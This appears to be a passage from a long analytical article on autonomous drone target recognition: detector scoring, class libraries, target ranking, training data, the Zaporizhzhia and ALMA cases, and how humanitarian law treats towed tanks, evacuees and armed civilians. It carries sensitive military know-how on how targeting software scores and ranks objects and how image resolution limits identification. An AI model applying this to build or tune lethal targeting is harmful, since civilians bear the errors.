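These scores don't have to add up to 1, so all of them can be low at once. Recent YOLO models, including the type that Scaleout used, work this way. In the table, subtracting 3 from the raw scores lowers the independent score for "truck" from 0.96 to 0.52. Subtracting 4 would lower it to 0.29, while softmax would still give 0.52. A system that drops everything below 0.4 would then report nothing if it used the independent scores. A detector trained with this formula would produce different raw scores, so the table compares two formulas, not two real products.

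Independent scoring can avoid mislabelling a tractor that resembles nothing in the library, because the tractor can fall below the threshold for every class. The detector then treats the tractor as background but still reports the tank. It probably misses the tractor's driver too, since he sits half hidden in a cab. It may draw a box around the neighbour on the road and label him a "person" if the library has such a class, but the output does not connect him with the tank.

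The two errors are hard to rank. With softmax, the system falsely reports an army truck and a tank driving in line, which looks like a small column. With independent scores, every reported label is true, but the output omits the object that explains the tank's movement. An operator who checks the video might notice that the "truck" has a tractor's large rear wheels, but someone who sees only the list of detections has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

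Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the missing class either. They measure how many of the listed objects the detector found and how many of its boxes were wrong. If nobody has marked the tractors in the test images, a detector that ignores them loses no points, while one that labels them "truck" does. Developers who tune a detector to score well will therefore tend to end up with one that ignores tractors.

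The choice of formula only partly determines which error occurs. Some detectors use softmax with a background class, so the same model may label one tractor a truck and discard another as background. Much depends on whether the training images contained unlabeled tractors or no tractors at all.

### From a label to a target

The software then reports only detections whose confidence reaches a threshold. *Online Planning for Sparse Ground Target Search* describes a simple version with a threshold of 0.4. The software examines the scene at several scales and declares as its target the object it detects at the most scales, breaking ties by highest average confidence. The softmax system above would report its tractor as a truck at that threshold, because its confidence in that label is 0.52. The 0.48 it assigned to other classes would normally disappear from the output. No threshold would make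 the system report a tractor. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would remove the false truck, but the output would then show the tank and nothing where the tractor is.

Tracking then links the boxes from successive frames and gives each object a path and a speed. A tank under tow has the same path as one driving slowly. Tracking can also make an error look more reliable. Scaleout's software averages its position estimates over successive detections and gives more weight to those with high confidence. In its field tests, single estimates were off by 0.5 to 5 per cent, and the average came within 1 to 2 metres of the target's true position. Averaging reduces random errors, such as jitter in a box's position, but it doesn't correct an error that repeats in every frame, such as a tractor labelled as a truck.

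A wrong class can even put the object in the wrong place. Scaleout's drone has no sensor for distance, so it works out how far away a vehicle is from the vehicle's known size:

distance = focal length × real size ÷ size in the image

To estimate distance, the software looks up an object's real size by its class. If it mistakes a tractor four metres long for a truck seven metres long, it will place the tractor 75 per cent too far away. All the estimates share that error, so averaging cannot remove it. The drone's camera may correct the course as it flies closer, but anyone who relies on the reported coordinates would look in the wrong spot.

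The drone also stores the position of a target it loses sight of, with the time and confidence of the last detection. It flies to that position while still searching, and steers towards the target once it detects it again above a confidence threshold. Scaleout mentions no check that the vehicle is the same one or that its surroundings have not changed. If the target was an empty tank, the stored record would not show that a tractor had since moved in front of it and villagers had climbed on top.

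When there are several candidates, the software ranks them. Scaleout uses a weighted formula based on each object's class, the number of sightings and the confidence, with criteria that people set for the mission. The company has not published the weights, but invented ones can illustrate the effect. If a missile launcher is worth 10 points and a truck 3, and the software multiplies the points by the confidence score, a doubtful launcher at 0.45 gets 4.5 points and a near-certain truck at 0.95 gets 2.85. The doubtful launcher ranks higher because a launcher would be a more valuable target. Such a ranking sends the drone towards the labels where a mistake matters most, unless the designers also require a high minimum confidence.

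Ranking has the same weakness as softmax. It compares the candidates with one another, so one always comes top, however poor they all are. Scaleout's description does not mention a deduction for nearby civilians. The mission criteria could in principle include one, but it would only work for people the detector reported.

Scaleout's drone shares its detection records with the ground station and other drones whenever it has a radio link, and the records can go straight into soldiers' map software. Scaleout presents this as a benefit because the team on the ground learns what the drone has found before it returns. But if the drone has labelled a tractor "truck", a soldier who receives that label with a position and a score cannot tell from those details that the object was a tractor.

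### What is known about class libraries in use

The full list of classes a weapon can recognise is almost never public. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) tabulates military systems with documented AI capabilities, including the US Project Maven and Russia's Lancet munition. The table gives each system's developer, country, use and status, but not the classes it recognises.

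The most direct evidence about a library used in an attack comes from Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Molniya, a small fixed-wing Russian drone, flew towards a petrol station in the city, 14 kilometres from the front line. It hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that the operators had sent the drone to the area without designating a target. Its software then chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks.

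The drone's computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, had no encryption, so investigators could read the terrain images that the drone used to navigate and the code that specified which object classes it should attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The only class that the press has named is propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) refers to "categories" in the plural, while Hindustan Times describes the Russian approach as a narrow classifier for a single class of object. It is therefore unclear whether the list had one class or several, and whether it included people.

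The evidence that the drones were autonomous is good but indirect. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that they carried cameras and minicomputers but no antennas for reaching an operator, and that none of the group of about six transmitted radio signals. It also notes that reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two such drones, but that the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. These accounts, like the short notice in Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), all retell one New York Times investigation of 24 August, which relied on Ukrainian officers, specialists and forensic investigators, so they count as one body of evidence, not five. Nvidia, however, independently confirmed that the photographs showed its modules.

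The three deaths do not show that the software misclassified anything. The drone missed its likely aim point because it failed to get past a building, and it may have recognised the propane tanks correctly. If its library contained only such objects, the people beside the wall were background to it, like the tractor's driver in the invented example, but nobody has shown that a class for people would have changed the drone's course. Propane tanks are the known entry in the library, and at a petrol station they are usually civilian objects. A class library is therefore only a list of things that somebody wants the weapon to find, and being on it does not make an object a military objective.

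Tom's Hardware reports that defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition software. This could work if the software relies on the tanks' outlines, but the report gives no evidence that it has worked.

Less is known about the V2U, a Russian attack drone that preceded the Molniya trials. OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, cites Ukrainian intelligence as saying that the drone searches for and selects targets on its own in the Sumy region, using computer vision and Nvidia Jetson Orin chips. Tom's Hardware adds that the drone had been in combat use since February 2025 and that Ukraine's military intelligence found the Nvidia module when it took one apart. Both reports identify the drone's hardware but not its object classes, and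 no list of those classes seems to be public.

Ukraine tests such systems too. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, said that Kyiv had tried a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. In most AI-guided strikes on both sides, however, an operator picks the target and the software only tracks it for the last seconds, after jamming has cut the radio link. A class label matters less in these strikes because the software can follow the selected object without classifying it.

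The clearest example of ranking is Sweden's January 2026 demonstration of ALMA, a programme to develop a cheap loitering munition. A drone from BAE Systems Bofors, running Scaleout's software, located several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320. People had set the parameters in advance, and a pilot stood by in case something went wrong. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, stresses that the drone also relied on a map drawn by a human. The drone therefore chose its target autonomously only within limits that people had set, including which vehicles were worth most.

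Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* says only that the ALMA model distinguishes "multiple target types". The company's February article on Karlskoga lists three: a TEL (a transporter erector launcher, which carries and fires missiles), a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. It does not list an engineering vehicle, which fits Tom's Hardware's view that these were separate demonstrations. None of the three is a civilian vehicle, but the list describes what the drone was to look for, and the detector may have had further classes that Scaleout does not mention.

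The civilian scenes from Ukraine include vehicles that are close to classes on these lists. The missile vehicles that farmers towed away in 2022 might well match a launcher class. Oleksandr Kryvtsov's mine-clearing tractor did much the same work as an armoured engineering vehicle. Nobody has published a test of Scaleout's software on either scene, so the labels it would assign are unknown.

### Training images and battlefield data

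A library also depends on the images used to train each class, and little is public about those in military training sets. Scaleout concedes that a model that is never updated reflects the conditions it was trained in and will perform worse with arctic surroundings, camouflage or new target classes. Its remedy is federated learning, in which each ground station trains the model on images its own unit has collected and shares only the changes to the model. A unit that meets a new kind of camouflage can then improve recognition for all the others without sharing its images.

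This should shorten the delay that made images of Russian vans out of date within months. Whether it helps with farmers depends on what the units label. Scaleout's examples of what units might learn are camouflage and new target types. A battalion that films a tractor has to notice it, decide that it matters and label it, and the battalion has more reason to spend that effort on enemy vehicles. An unlabeled tractor goes into the next round of training as background.

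According to Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*, Scaleout and AI Verse are combining federated learning with synthetic data, meaning computer-generated training images, partly because moving real operational footage is difficult. Synthetic images could help with rare civilian scenes, since a designer can place a tractor in front of a tank as easily as a tree beside it, but somebody has to think of the scene first. The companies have not said what share of their images is synthetic or whether any show civilians.

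CSIS also says that target recognition in Ukraine requires continuous updates with real-world data as the enemy changes its methods. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* judged that drones with machine learning could perform tasks they had been trained for, but still needed people to identify targets and adapt the models to new conditions. Its claim about identifying targets is out of date if the reports from Zaporizhzhia are right, but its claim about adapting the models still holds, and Scaleout's own account supports it.

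Simmons-Edler and colleagues use "brittleness" to mean a rapid loss of performance outside the training data, sometimes caused by variations a person would consider irrelevant. Their hypothetical example is a model that learned to identify vehicles in forests and misidentifies them in a desert. They also argue that broad training is not enough if the tests are narrow. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it does well in temperate Europe may make it worse in the tropics, even if the training set included tropical images. For the towing scene, this means that adding pictures of tractors helps only if the developer keeps testing with tractors.

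A well-known early example dates from October 2020, when David Viens, a vice-president of the sensor company FLIR, presented a drone whose software, he said, could tell armed people from unarmed ones and military vehicles from civilian ones. Breaking Defense's *Industry Starts Work On Weapons That Can See; Autonomy Comes Next* reports that, in the accompanying video, the software briefly put the same box around a tree as around a person walking in a car park a few feet away. A screenshot shows both labelled as people. Popular Science retold the story the following year without the word "briefly".

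The tree example shows that a detector with a class for people could apply it to something quite different, in a video that the company had chosen to present. One brief error in one demonstration can't establish an error rate or show how detectors perform in 2026. In the discussion around the example, which is still relevant, Patrick Biltgen of Perspecta, an American contractor, said that algorithms learn what things look like under optimal conditions and that many of them deliberately remove outlier data. He asked whether developers should instead favour "the weird stuff" in training, because a war was almost certain to produce things nobody had seen. Removing outliers would delete pictures such as one of a tractor towing a tank.

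Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns* (2021) describes this gap more generally. According to UNIDIR (2021), the institute's announcement of the study, the data a system collects must be complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data used to develop and test it. A sharp photograph of the tow can be accurate and relevant but match nothing in the training set, and it is also incomplete if the cable is too thin to see. Holland Michel concludes that because battlefield data are messier than laboratory data, nobody can expect a system to perform exactly the same in use as in testing.

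The study is a general analysis that did not measure any weapon's errors, but it explains why testing helps even when it does not fix a fault. According to Popular Science, soldiers who learn from testing that a camera confuses trees with people can watch for that mistake. If the mistake never came up in testing, they have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting. Holland Michel gave the magazine the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports very few civilians in an area. Soldiers acting on that report would not necessarily know it was wrong, and in a fast-moving situation they might not have time to check.

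## When the label is right and the conclusion is wrong

When software labels a tank that a farmer is towing as a tank, the label is correct, so testing for labelling mistakes would not teach soldiers to watch for this case. Better recognition can also lead to more attacks on farmers. In an invented example, a drone attacks everything it labels "tank" and flies over a hundred tanks that farmers are towing. If an upgrade increases the number its software recognises from 80 to 99, the drone attacks 19 more.

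Whether any of those attacks would be lawful depends mainly on Additional Protocol I. Articles 50 to 52 set out whom and what an army may attack, and Article 57 lists the precautions it must take. A civilian loses protection by directly participating in hostilities, but the treaty does not define direct participation. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), published after five meetings with 40 to 50 legal experts each, defines it in detail. It is not binding, and the experts did not agree on everything in it, but some of its examples are close to the scenes from Ukraine.

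### The tank behind the tractor

The tank and the farmer towing it have to be assessed separately. A tank with fuel and a crew in the middle of a battle easily meets both conditions for a military objective, because it contributes effectively to military action and its loss would give the attacker a definite advantage. The label "tank" is also correct for any tank under tow, but whether that tank meets the conditions depends partly on who is attacking. A Ukrainian drone operator would gain nothing by destroying a Russian tank that a farmer is about to hand to the Ukrainian army. A Russian operator looking at the same picture might gain a good deal, because Ukraine could soon use the tank in combat. Neither side would gain anything by destroying a burnt-out hull on its way to a scrapyard.

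The farmer is a civilian, so nobody may target him unless he is taking a direct part in hostilities. For ICRC, an act counts as direct participation only if it meets three conditions:

- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
- Direct causation: the act causes that harm in one step, or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does.
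- Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to cause that harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

The ICRC gives no example of a farmer towing away a tank, but several of its examples are relevant. Taking control of an enemy's military objects, or denying the enemy the use of equipment, causes enough harm to meet the first condition, so towing away a tank that its crew might come back for would probably meet it too. Transporting weapons is only indirect participation unless it forms part of a specific operation. Towing the tank away deprives Russia of it in one step, whereas giving Ukraine a tank that it may use months later only builds up Ukraine's capacity. The ICRC also mentions people who steal military equipment for private use, who may do enough harm but are not acting for either side.

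The table applies these conditions to four versions of the scene. The results are inferences from the guidance, and a court might disagree with some of them.

| What the farmer does | Enough harm? | Direct? | For one side against the other? | Direct participation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a working tank before its army can recover it, to give to the other army | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
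| Takes the same tank at the same moment to sell as scrap | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Delivers a tank to the other army after its owners have withdrawn for good | Doubtful | No | Yes | No |
| Drags a wreck off his field so that he can plough | No | No | No | No |

So it matters whether the farmer wants scrap or means to hand the tank over to his own country's army, at least while the army that left it could still return. His feelings matter much less. The ICRC distinguishes the objective purpose of an act from the person's state of mind, and accepts that even civilians forced to take part may lose their protection. A man who takes the tank to his country's army only for a reward is still helping that army, while one who sells it for his own profit is not, even if he hates the invaders.

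Vitaliy Denysenko, who pulled an MT-LB out of a field at Mala Rogan after the Russians had left, fits the third row. Viktor Kychuk's group, who rode off on a T-80 under shellfire at Slatyne, come closer to the first row if the Russians could still have recovered the tank and the group meant to deny it to them. Even then, they would have lost protection only during the act and the journey there and back.

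Oleksandr Kryvtsov cleared mines with an armoured tractor. The ICRC considers clearing the enemy's mines harmful enough to meet the first condition. But because Kryvtsov did it to sow grain, after the Russians had left, his work lacked the required connection with the fighting. If he had used the same tractor to open a lane for an assault, he would probably have been a participant.

A military object can be a lawful target even when the civilian operating it is protected from attack. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who drives ammunition from a factory to a port. The truck is a lawful target but the driver is not, so anyone who attacks the truck must take his probable death into account. If he instead delivers the ammunition to a firing position at the front, he is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities. The label "ammunition truck" would be correct on both journeys,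 even though the driver's legal status would almost certainly differ.

To decide correctly about the towed tank, a system would have to determine whether the tank works or is worth repairing, whether its former crew could still recover it, who will receive it and what they will do with it. It would also have to determine whether the farmer is acting for an army. Burn marks or a missing track may show that the tank is a wreck, but an image of the road does not show where the tank is going or who sent the farmer.

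### The army truck full of evacuees

An army truck is military by nature and could carry shells later, so destroying it could offer a definite military advantage even while it is evacuating civilians from a flooded town. Its civilian passengers keep their protection, because riding in an army vehicle to escape is not a hostile act. The ICRC takes the same view of refugees who hinder an army by blocking a strategically important road, because they are fleeing and do not mean to help the other side. Civilians who block the road to delay one army while another withdraws may lose their protection.

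Any soldiers also on board remain lawful targets whatever they are doing, unless they have surrendered or can no longer fight. Under Article 50(3), the civilians around them keep their protection. The fighters who travelled with families from the flooded villages near Kherson therefore did not turn those families into targets.

Once an attacker has correctly concluded that the truck is a military objective, the rule of proportionality applies. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The treaty provides no formula for this comparison. Destroying one ordinary truck could hardly justify killing dozens of people on its roof. If the truck were also carrying the last missile for an air defence battery, the advantage would be greater and the judgement harder. The number of passengers affects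 the decision as much as the type of vehicle does. If the software reports only a truck, the attacker may assume that no civilians would be harmed.

Article 57 also requires attackers to take precautions beyond labelling the target. They must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose means and methods that minimise harm to civilians. If they can choose between targets that offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. For an evacuation truck, this might mean waiting until the passengers have got off, or attacking another truck. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. A person watching the video might notice a dog and some children in the last seconds before a strike. If nobody is watching, the attack will go ahead unless the software checks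 for people and can call it off.

In some cases the law gives the rescuers more protection than their vehicles suggest. Additional Protocol I lists evacuation and rescue as civil defence tasks and protects organisations that authorities assign exclusively to such tasks. Soldiers can qualify too, but only if their army has permanently assigned them to civil defence, they perform no other military duties during the conflict, and they display the international sign, a blue triangle on an orange background. The national guard teams who came to rescue people from the flood at Kherson probably would not qualify if they returned to ordinary duties afterwards. A developer could easily add the blue triangle to a class library. But crews who expect drone attacks have a reason to remove their markings, as Gennady Yudin's crew did, and the passengers are not fighters just because the sign is missing.

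To attack such a truck lawfully, a system would have to determine how many people were aboard and which of them were civilians. It would have to estimate how much the enemy needed the truck, including what it was likely to carry next. It would also have to determine whether the truck would soon be empty and whether attacking another target would serve the same purpose. Better classification of trucks would not meet any of these requirements, although a detector that reliably counted people would help with the first.

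### The civilian with a rifle

Carrying a rifle is not in itself a hostile act, and the ICRC limits direct participation in hostilities to specific acts. A civilian with a rifle therefore loses protection during each hostile act and regains it afterwards. The ICRC calls this the "revolving door" of civilian protection and admits that it may make things harder for the opposing forces. It defends the rule by arguing that even repeated participation does not reliably predict what a civilian will do next.

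Different rules apply if the man is not a civilian. An opposing army may attack a soldier at any time unless he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC applies the same rule to a member of an organised armed group whose continuing job is to fight. Participants in a *levée en masse* are not civilians either.

The people who took rifles from the Ukrainian government in February 2022 could have had different legal statuses. Someone who joined a military unit became a soldier. Someone who went out with his neighbours to resist an approaching column may have been part of a *levée en masse*, provided that they carried their weapons openly and respected the laws of war. Someone who kept the rifle at home and never joined the fighting remained a civilian. A soldier who leaves the army and returns to civilian life becomes a civilian again, even if he still owns a gun and walks like a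 soldier.

A civilian who uses necessary and proportionate force, including rifle fire, against soldiers who are unlawfully attacking him, looting, or trying to rape or murder someone is not taking part in hostilities. Otherwise, the ICRC points out, an unlawful attack would become lawful as soon as the victim fought back. By the same reasoning, a police officer who shoots down a drone that is attacking evacuees may be acting in self-defence, provided that the officer is a civilian, which excludes police whom the state has incorporated into its armed forces.

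Civil defence workers may carry light weapons to defend themselves or keep order. Where ground fighting is under way or likely, the parties should limit them to handguns so they are easier to tell from combatants. Workers who carry longer guns still keep their protection once the other side has recognised them as civil defence personnel, but an enemy who sees only the gun may never recognise them.

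Unarmed people can also take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's examples include a lookout at an ambush and someone who sits in a restaurant and phones targeting information to an attacking air force. A detector that looks for rifles would miss the person with the phone. It might flag two men walking along the same road with the same kind of gun, one going hunting and the other going to an ambush. The hunter is protected, but the other man is not, because travelling to a hostile act counts as part of the act.

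A box labelled "rifle" identifies only what the man is holding. The system would also have to establish whether he belongs to an armed force or group and, if he is a civilian, what he is doing or about to do with the rifle. If he is shooting, it would have to establish at whom and why. A long recording might show some of this, and a uniform would be useful evidence.

### What the law requires when there is doubt

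Under Article 50(1), anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The ICRC applies the same approach to conduct, so if it is unclear whether the farmer is taking a direct part in hostilities, an attacker must presume that he is not. How certain the attacker must be depends on the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake would cause to the attacker's own forces or to civilians, and the standard is different from that of a criminal trial.

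The presumption of civilian status is narrower for objects than for people, because Article 52(3) covers only objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes". That excludes tanks and army trucks. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a towed tank is a military objective, but if they still can't tell whether it is of use to any army, the treaty does not require them to presume that it isn't. It does require them to presume that the farmer on the tractor towing it is a civilian if they are in doubt about him.

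The gap may be wider still. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, argue in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that Article 52(3) does not cover means of transport, because people do not ordinarily devote them solely to civilian purposes. On that reading, an evacuation crew's van might get no presumption even if it had never belonged to an army. A farm tractor is a harder case, since it is mainly for working fields. The presumption also applies only to how somebody is using an object, not to claims that its location or intended future use makes it a target.

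Nasu and Watts stress that neither default applies when there is no reason to question the target. This makes a high confidence score risky. A low score might prompt the operator to look again, but if a recogniser labels an object "tank" with a score of 0.97, the operator has little reason to doubt the label and may not think to ask whether the tank is still a military objective.

States also differ over how much doubt is enough for the rule to apply. The United Kingdom applies it only to "substantial doubt", a limit it set out in a statement when it ratified the treaty. Gaudreau explains in a study of such statements that their content determines whether they change the obligation or only interpret it, whatever the state calls them. Norway's military manual calls for weighing the doubt against the consequences of not attacking, while Australia's gives people the benefit of the doubt. Denmark's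 has a separate passage on when the presumption does not apply. Different armies could therefore make different decisions from the same uncertain picture.

The United States never joined Additional Protocol I, and from 2015 its Law of War Manual denied that there was any legal presumption of civilian status. It argued that a presumption would demand unrealistic certainty in combat and might encourage fighters to hide among civilians. The Pentagon reversed this position on 31 July 2023. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, the general counsel's announcement in Just Security, also mentions a new part of the Manual on feasible precautions to verify targets.

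This presumption applies to all objects, so on paper it covers the towed tank that Article 52(3) leaves out. In practice it may add little, because most commanders would probably treat a correct "tank" label as information that the object is a military objective. The Department of Defense also said that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments. The change should matter more for an unmarked van or a man with a rifle, because the label alone is weaker evidence in those cases.

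Several military lawyers disliked the change. Nasu and Watts complained that it goes further than the treaty by making soldiers start by assuming that everything around them is civilian. In another post in the Articles of War series *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, a lawyer who had advised on targeting wrote that doubt almost always exists and that nobody had stated how much certainty would overcome the presumption. *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* (Voss, 2023) likewise found that the revision significantly changed the department's reading of the law but left confusion about how to apply it. The critics have a point about the missing threshold, because a developer who wanted to program the rule would need one, and neither the Manual nor the treaty gives a number to compare with a confidence score.

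Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a longer commentary published about three weeks after the change, accepts that some doubt does not rule out an attack. But it disagrees with the Manual's view that measures against cognitive bias, such as training, go beyond what the law requires. The commentary argues that if a force knows that bias leads to misidentification and knows how to reduce it, reducing it is part of the legal duty to take feasible precautions. By the same reasoning, a force that knows its detector has no class for tractors would have to look for them in some other way, if it could.

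The 2023 text still appears to be in force, but the manual has less effect if fewer people apply it. In *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Human Rights Watch accuses Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth of systematically weakening the safeguards around it. He removed senior military lawyers, including the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force legal services, and abolished the "civilian environment teams" that were meant to limit harm to civilians. Human Rights Watch is a critic of these policies, and its account does not show how they affected any particular attack.

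A 2019 strike at Baghuz, Syria, shows how much the treatment of doubt can matter. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, recount that the US ground commander received incorrect confirmation that no civilians were in the area. The military later counted sixteen fighters and four civilians among the dead. It did not classify another sixty of the dead as civilians, partly, according to the New York Times, because women and children in the Islamic State sometimes took up arms. Under a rule like Article 50(1), anyone whose status remained in doubt would have counted as a civilian despite that possibility.

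An attack described as a mistake may still be a war crime. Hathaway and Khan found that several international courts, though not consistently, have treated recklessness as sufficient intent. They leave the question of AI open, but ask whether states would have a duty to find and correct the errors of such systems. That question is especially relevant to an error that a system makes every time it processes a certain kind of scene.

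### Whether a tank is always a target

One school of legal thought holds that some objects are targetable by nature. Armies build tanks, missile launchers and military radars to fight, and destroying the enemy's is nearly always an advantage in war. On this view, a weapon needs only a narrow class library of such objects. It can ignore tractors, lorries and people because it attacks only objects in that library. A commander can deal with the remaining risks by choosing where and when to use the weapon.

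The argument has some support in accepted law. The ICRC treats the ammunition truck as a lawful target even on its way to a port, far from the front, regardless of who is driving. Some situations also leave people too little time to decide. The August Articles of War commentary discusses defences against hypersonic and cyber attacks, and accepts that the decision that something is a military objective could be "human or otherwise". It provisionally places the duty of good faith on those who procure, test, activate and command such systems. But an incoming missile is a much easier case than a tank on a farm road, because a farmer could be taking the tank home.

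The opposing school holds that every target must be judged in context. Under Article 52(2), an object's nature is only one of four ways it can contribute to military action, and all four require a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Joshua Hughes, a legal researcher at Lancaster University, concluded that target recognition based on deep learning could comply with the law in some very narrow circumstances, but that it risked selecting unlawful targets because the algorithms cannot comprehend context. He was also concerned that they can appear to work as intended when they do not, which prevents operators, commanders and weapons reviewers from carrying out their legal duties properly. He opposed using the algorithms in fully autonomous weapons unless developers could make them explain their decisions and understand the context.

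Hughes relied on sources from 2019 and earlier, and newer models can describe much more of a scene than the classifiers of that time. This weakens his claim about what algorithms can comprehend, but not the legal argument, because even a correct description such as "a tractor towing a tank" doesn't establish whether the tank runs or which army will get it.

The two schools disagree mainly about when somebody has to assess the military advantage. If commanders know that an area contains only enemy forces, they may reasonably decide beforehand that destroying any working tank there would be an advantage, and a short list of target classes could then be enough for a short time. They have still judged the context, but earlier and for many tanks at once, and their judgment holds only while the conditions behind it last. Near Kharkiv in the spring of 2022, those conditions could change within days,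 as one army withdrew and farmers came out to collect what it had left, but a drone with "tank" in its target library would have recognised the vehicles equally well before and after the change.

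## Civilian objects taken for weapons and military vehicles

A rake that looks like a rifle from a distance gets the wrong label, whereas a towed tank is correctly labeled a tank. In the best-documented wartime cases of mislabeling, people made the mistake while looking through a sight or watching a screen. These cases show which details an image can lose and how observers fill the gaps, but not how often software would make the same mistakes. The clearest software error of this kind happened at a school.

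### Why a rake can look like a rifle

Each pixel of a camera image covers a patch of the scene, and the patch grows with distance. The width of the whole scene is:

width = 2 × distance × tan(half the field of view)

A camera with a 10-degree field of view sees a strip about 175 metres wide at 1,000 metres. If its image is 1,920 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 9 centimetres. A rifle 90 centimetres long and 5 centimetres thick would be about 10 pixels long but only about half a pixel wide, and much of a rake would be about as narrow. Each pixel would blend the object with the ground behind it, so either one would appear as a short row of slightly darker pixels. A rifle's curved magazine might add a pixel or two to one side of the row. A full-length rake would make a longer row, unless the person carrying it hid part of the handle.

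The classic rule for how much detail people need comes from John Johnson, a scientist at the US Army's night vision laboratory. In 1957 and 1958 he asked volunteers to identify scale models through image intensifiers, devices that brighten a dim scene. He measured detail as the number of line pairs, each one dark and one light line, that fitted across the target. A line pair takes two pixels on a digital screen. The table gives the detail at which an observer succeeds half the time, and the last column applies it to the camera above.

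| Task | What the observer can tell | Line pairs | Pixels | Size needed at 1,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something is there | 1.0 ± 0.25 | 2 | 18 cm |
| Orientation | Whether it is upright or lying flat, symmetrical or not | 1.4 ± 0.35 | 2.8 | 26 cm |
| Recognition | What type of thing it is, such as a person or a car | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 8 | 73 cm |
| Identification | Which specific thing it is, such as a man or a woman | 6.4 ± 1.5 | 12.8 | 1.17 m |

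The rifle has about five line pairs along its length, which would be enough for recognition but not identification. Across its thickness it has about a quarter of a line pair, too little even for detection. Johnson's method uses the smaller dimension, although a thin object can still show up if it contrasts strongly with the ground. To get eight pixels across the rifle's thickness from 1,000 metres, the camera would have to zoom in until its view was only 12 metres wide.

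Vehicles are easier. A truck 2.5 metres high would be 27 pixels high in the same image, more than twice what identification requires.

These thresholds are only a rough guide. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, consider them sufficient for their time but out of step with current research. Later models also account for weather, the contents of the scene and the position of the object, though researchers have done little to test how much observers differ from one another. Johnson's numbers describe human eyesight, and a detector may need more or fewer pixels. Most importantly, they predict how often an observer will succeed, not what an observer who fails will believe he has seen. Somebody may shoot if an observer mistakes a rake for a rifle, whereas a report of "something long" would do little harm.

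Even a sharp image can lack the detail needed to identify an object. A thermal camera records mainly the heat that surfaces give off, so a blue vest and a green one look alike if they are equally warm, and printed lettering can disappear. A view from directly above hides height, so a tripod at eye level looks much like one at knee level. Cover can hide part of an object or most of a scene. Trees and a courtyard overhang limited the view in a 2021 drone strike in Kabul, according to the US investigation quoted by Airwars (2023), a group that tracks civilian harm from military action.

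### The tractor that Russia presented as a Leopard

On 5 June 2023 the Russian embassy in Washington announced that Russian forces had "annihilated" eight Leopards, German-made tanks that Ukraine had been expecting from its allies. Russian Life's *Shooting up Deeres* (2023) reports that Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu gave the same figure the next day without any proof. His ministry then posted a video, which Russian state media said came from the thermal camera of a Ka-52 attack helicopter. The video shows several black silhouettes in a field at night. A missile hits one, and a voice says "Direct hit!" in Russian.

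The Associated Press compared the silhouettes with known vehicles, and Biesecker (2023) reported in *Russia claims it blew up 8 Leopard tanks in Ukraine* that they appeared to be two combine harvesters and a self-propelled sprayer, a specialised tractor. The missile hit the sprayer, which stood high off the ground on four large wheels. A Leopard 2 is low and runs on tracks. Russia also claimed to have destroyed three French AMX-10s, which have six wheels each.

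The machines were also stationary, and their black colour in the thermal image meant their engines were cold. Two military vehicle experts told the AP that crews near the front usually hide their tanks among vegetation or behind buildings and would be very unlikely to park in the open. These cues are weaker evidence than the wheels, because a real tank can also have a cold engine, and a careless crew might park it in the open. But an observer could use them even when the vehicle's outline is blurred, because they don't depend on fine detail.

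Both experts, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War and Valentin Châtelet of the Atlantic Council, agreed that the vehicle was not a Leopard. Pro-war Russian bloggers reached a similar conclusion, which is useful support because they had no wish to embarrass their own army. One of their Telegram channels, Military Informant, matched the silhouettes to John Deere farm machinery. Doak (2023), in a fact check for the company Logically, was more cautious about the exact type of machine but also ruled out a Leopard.

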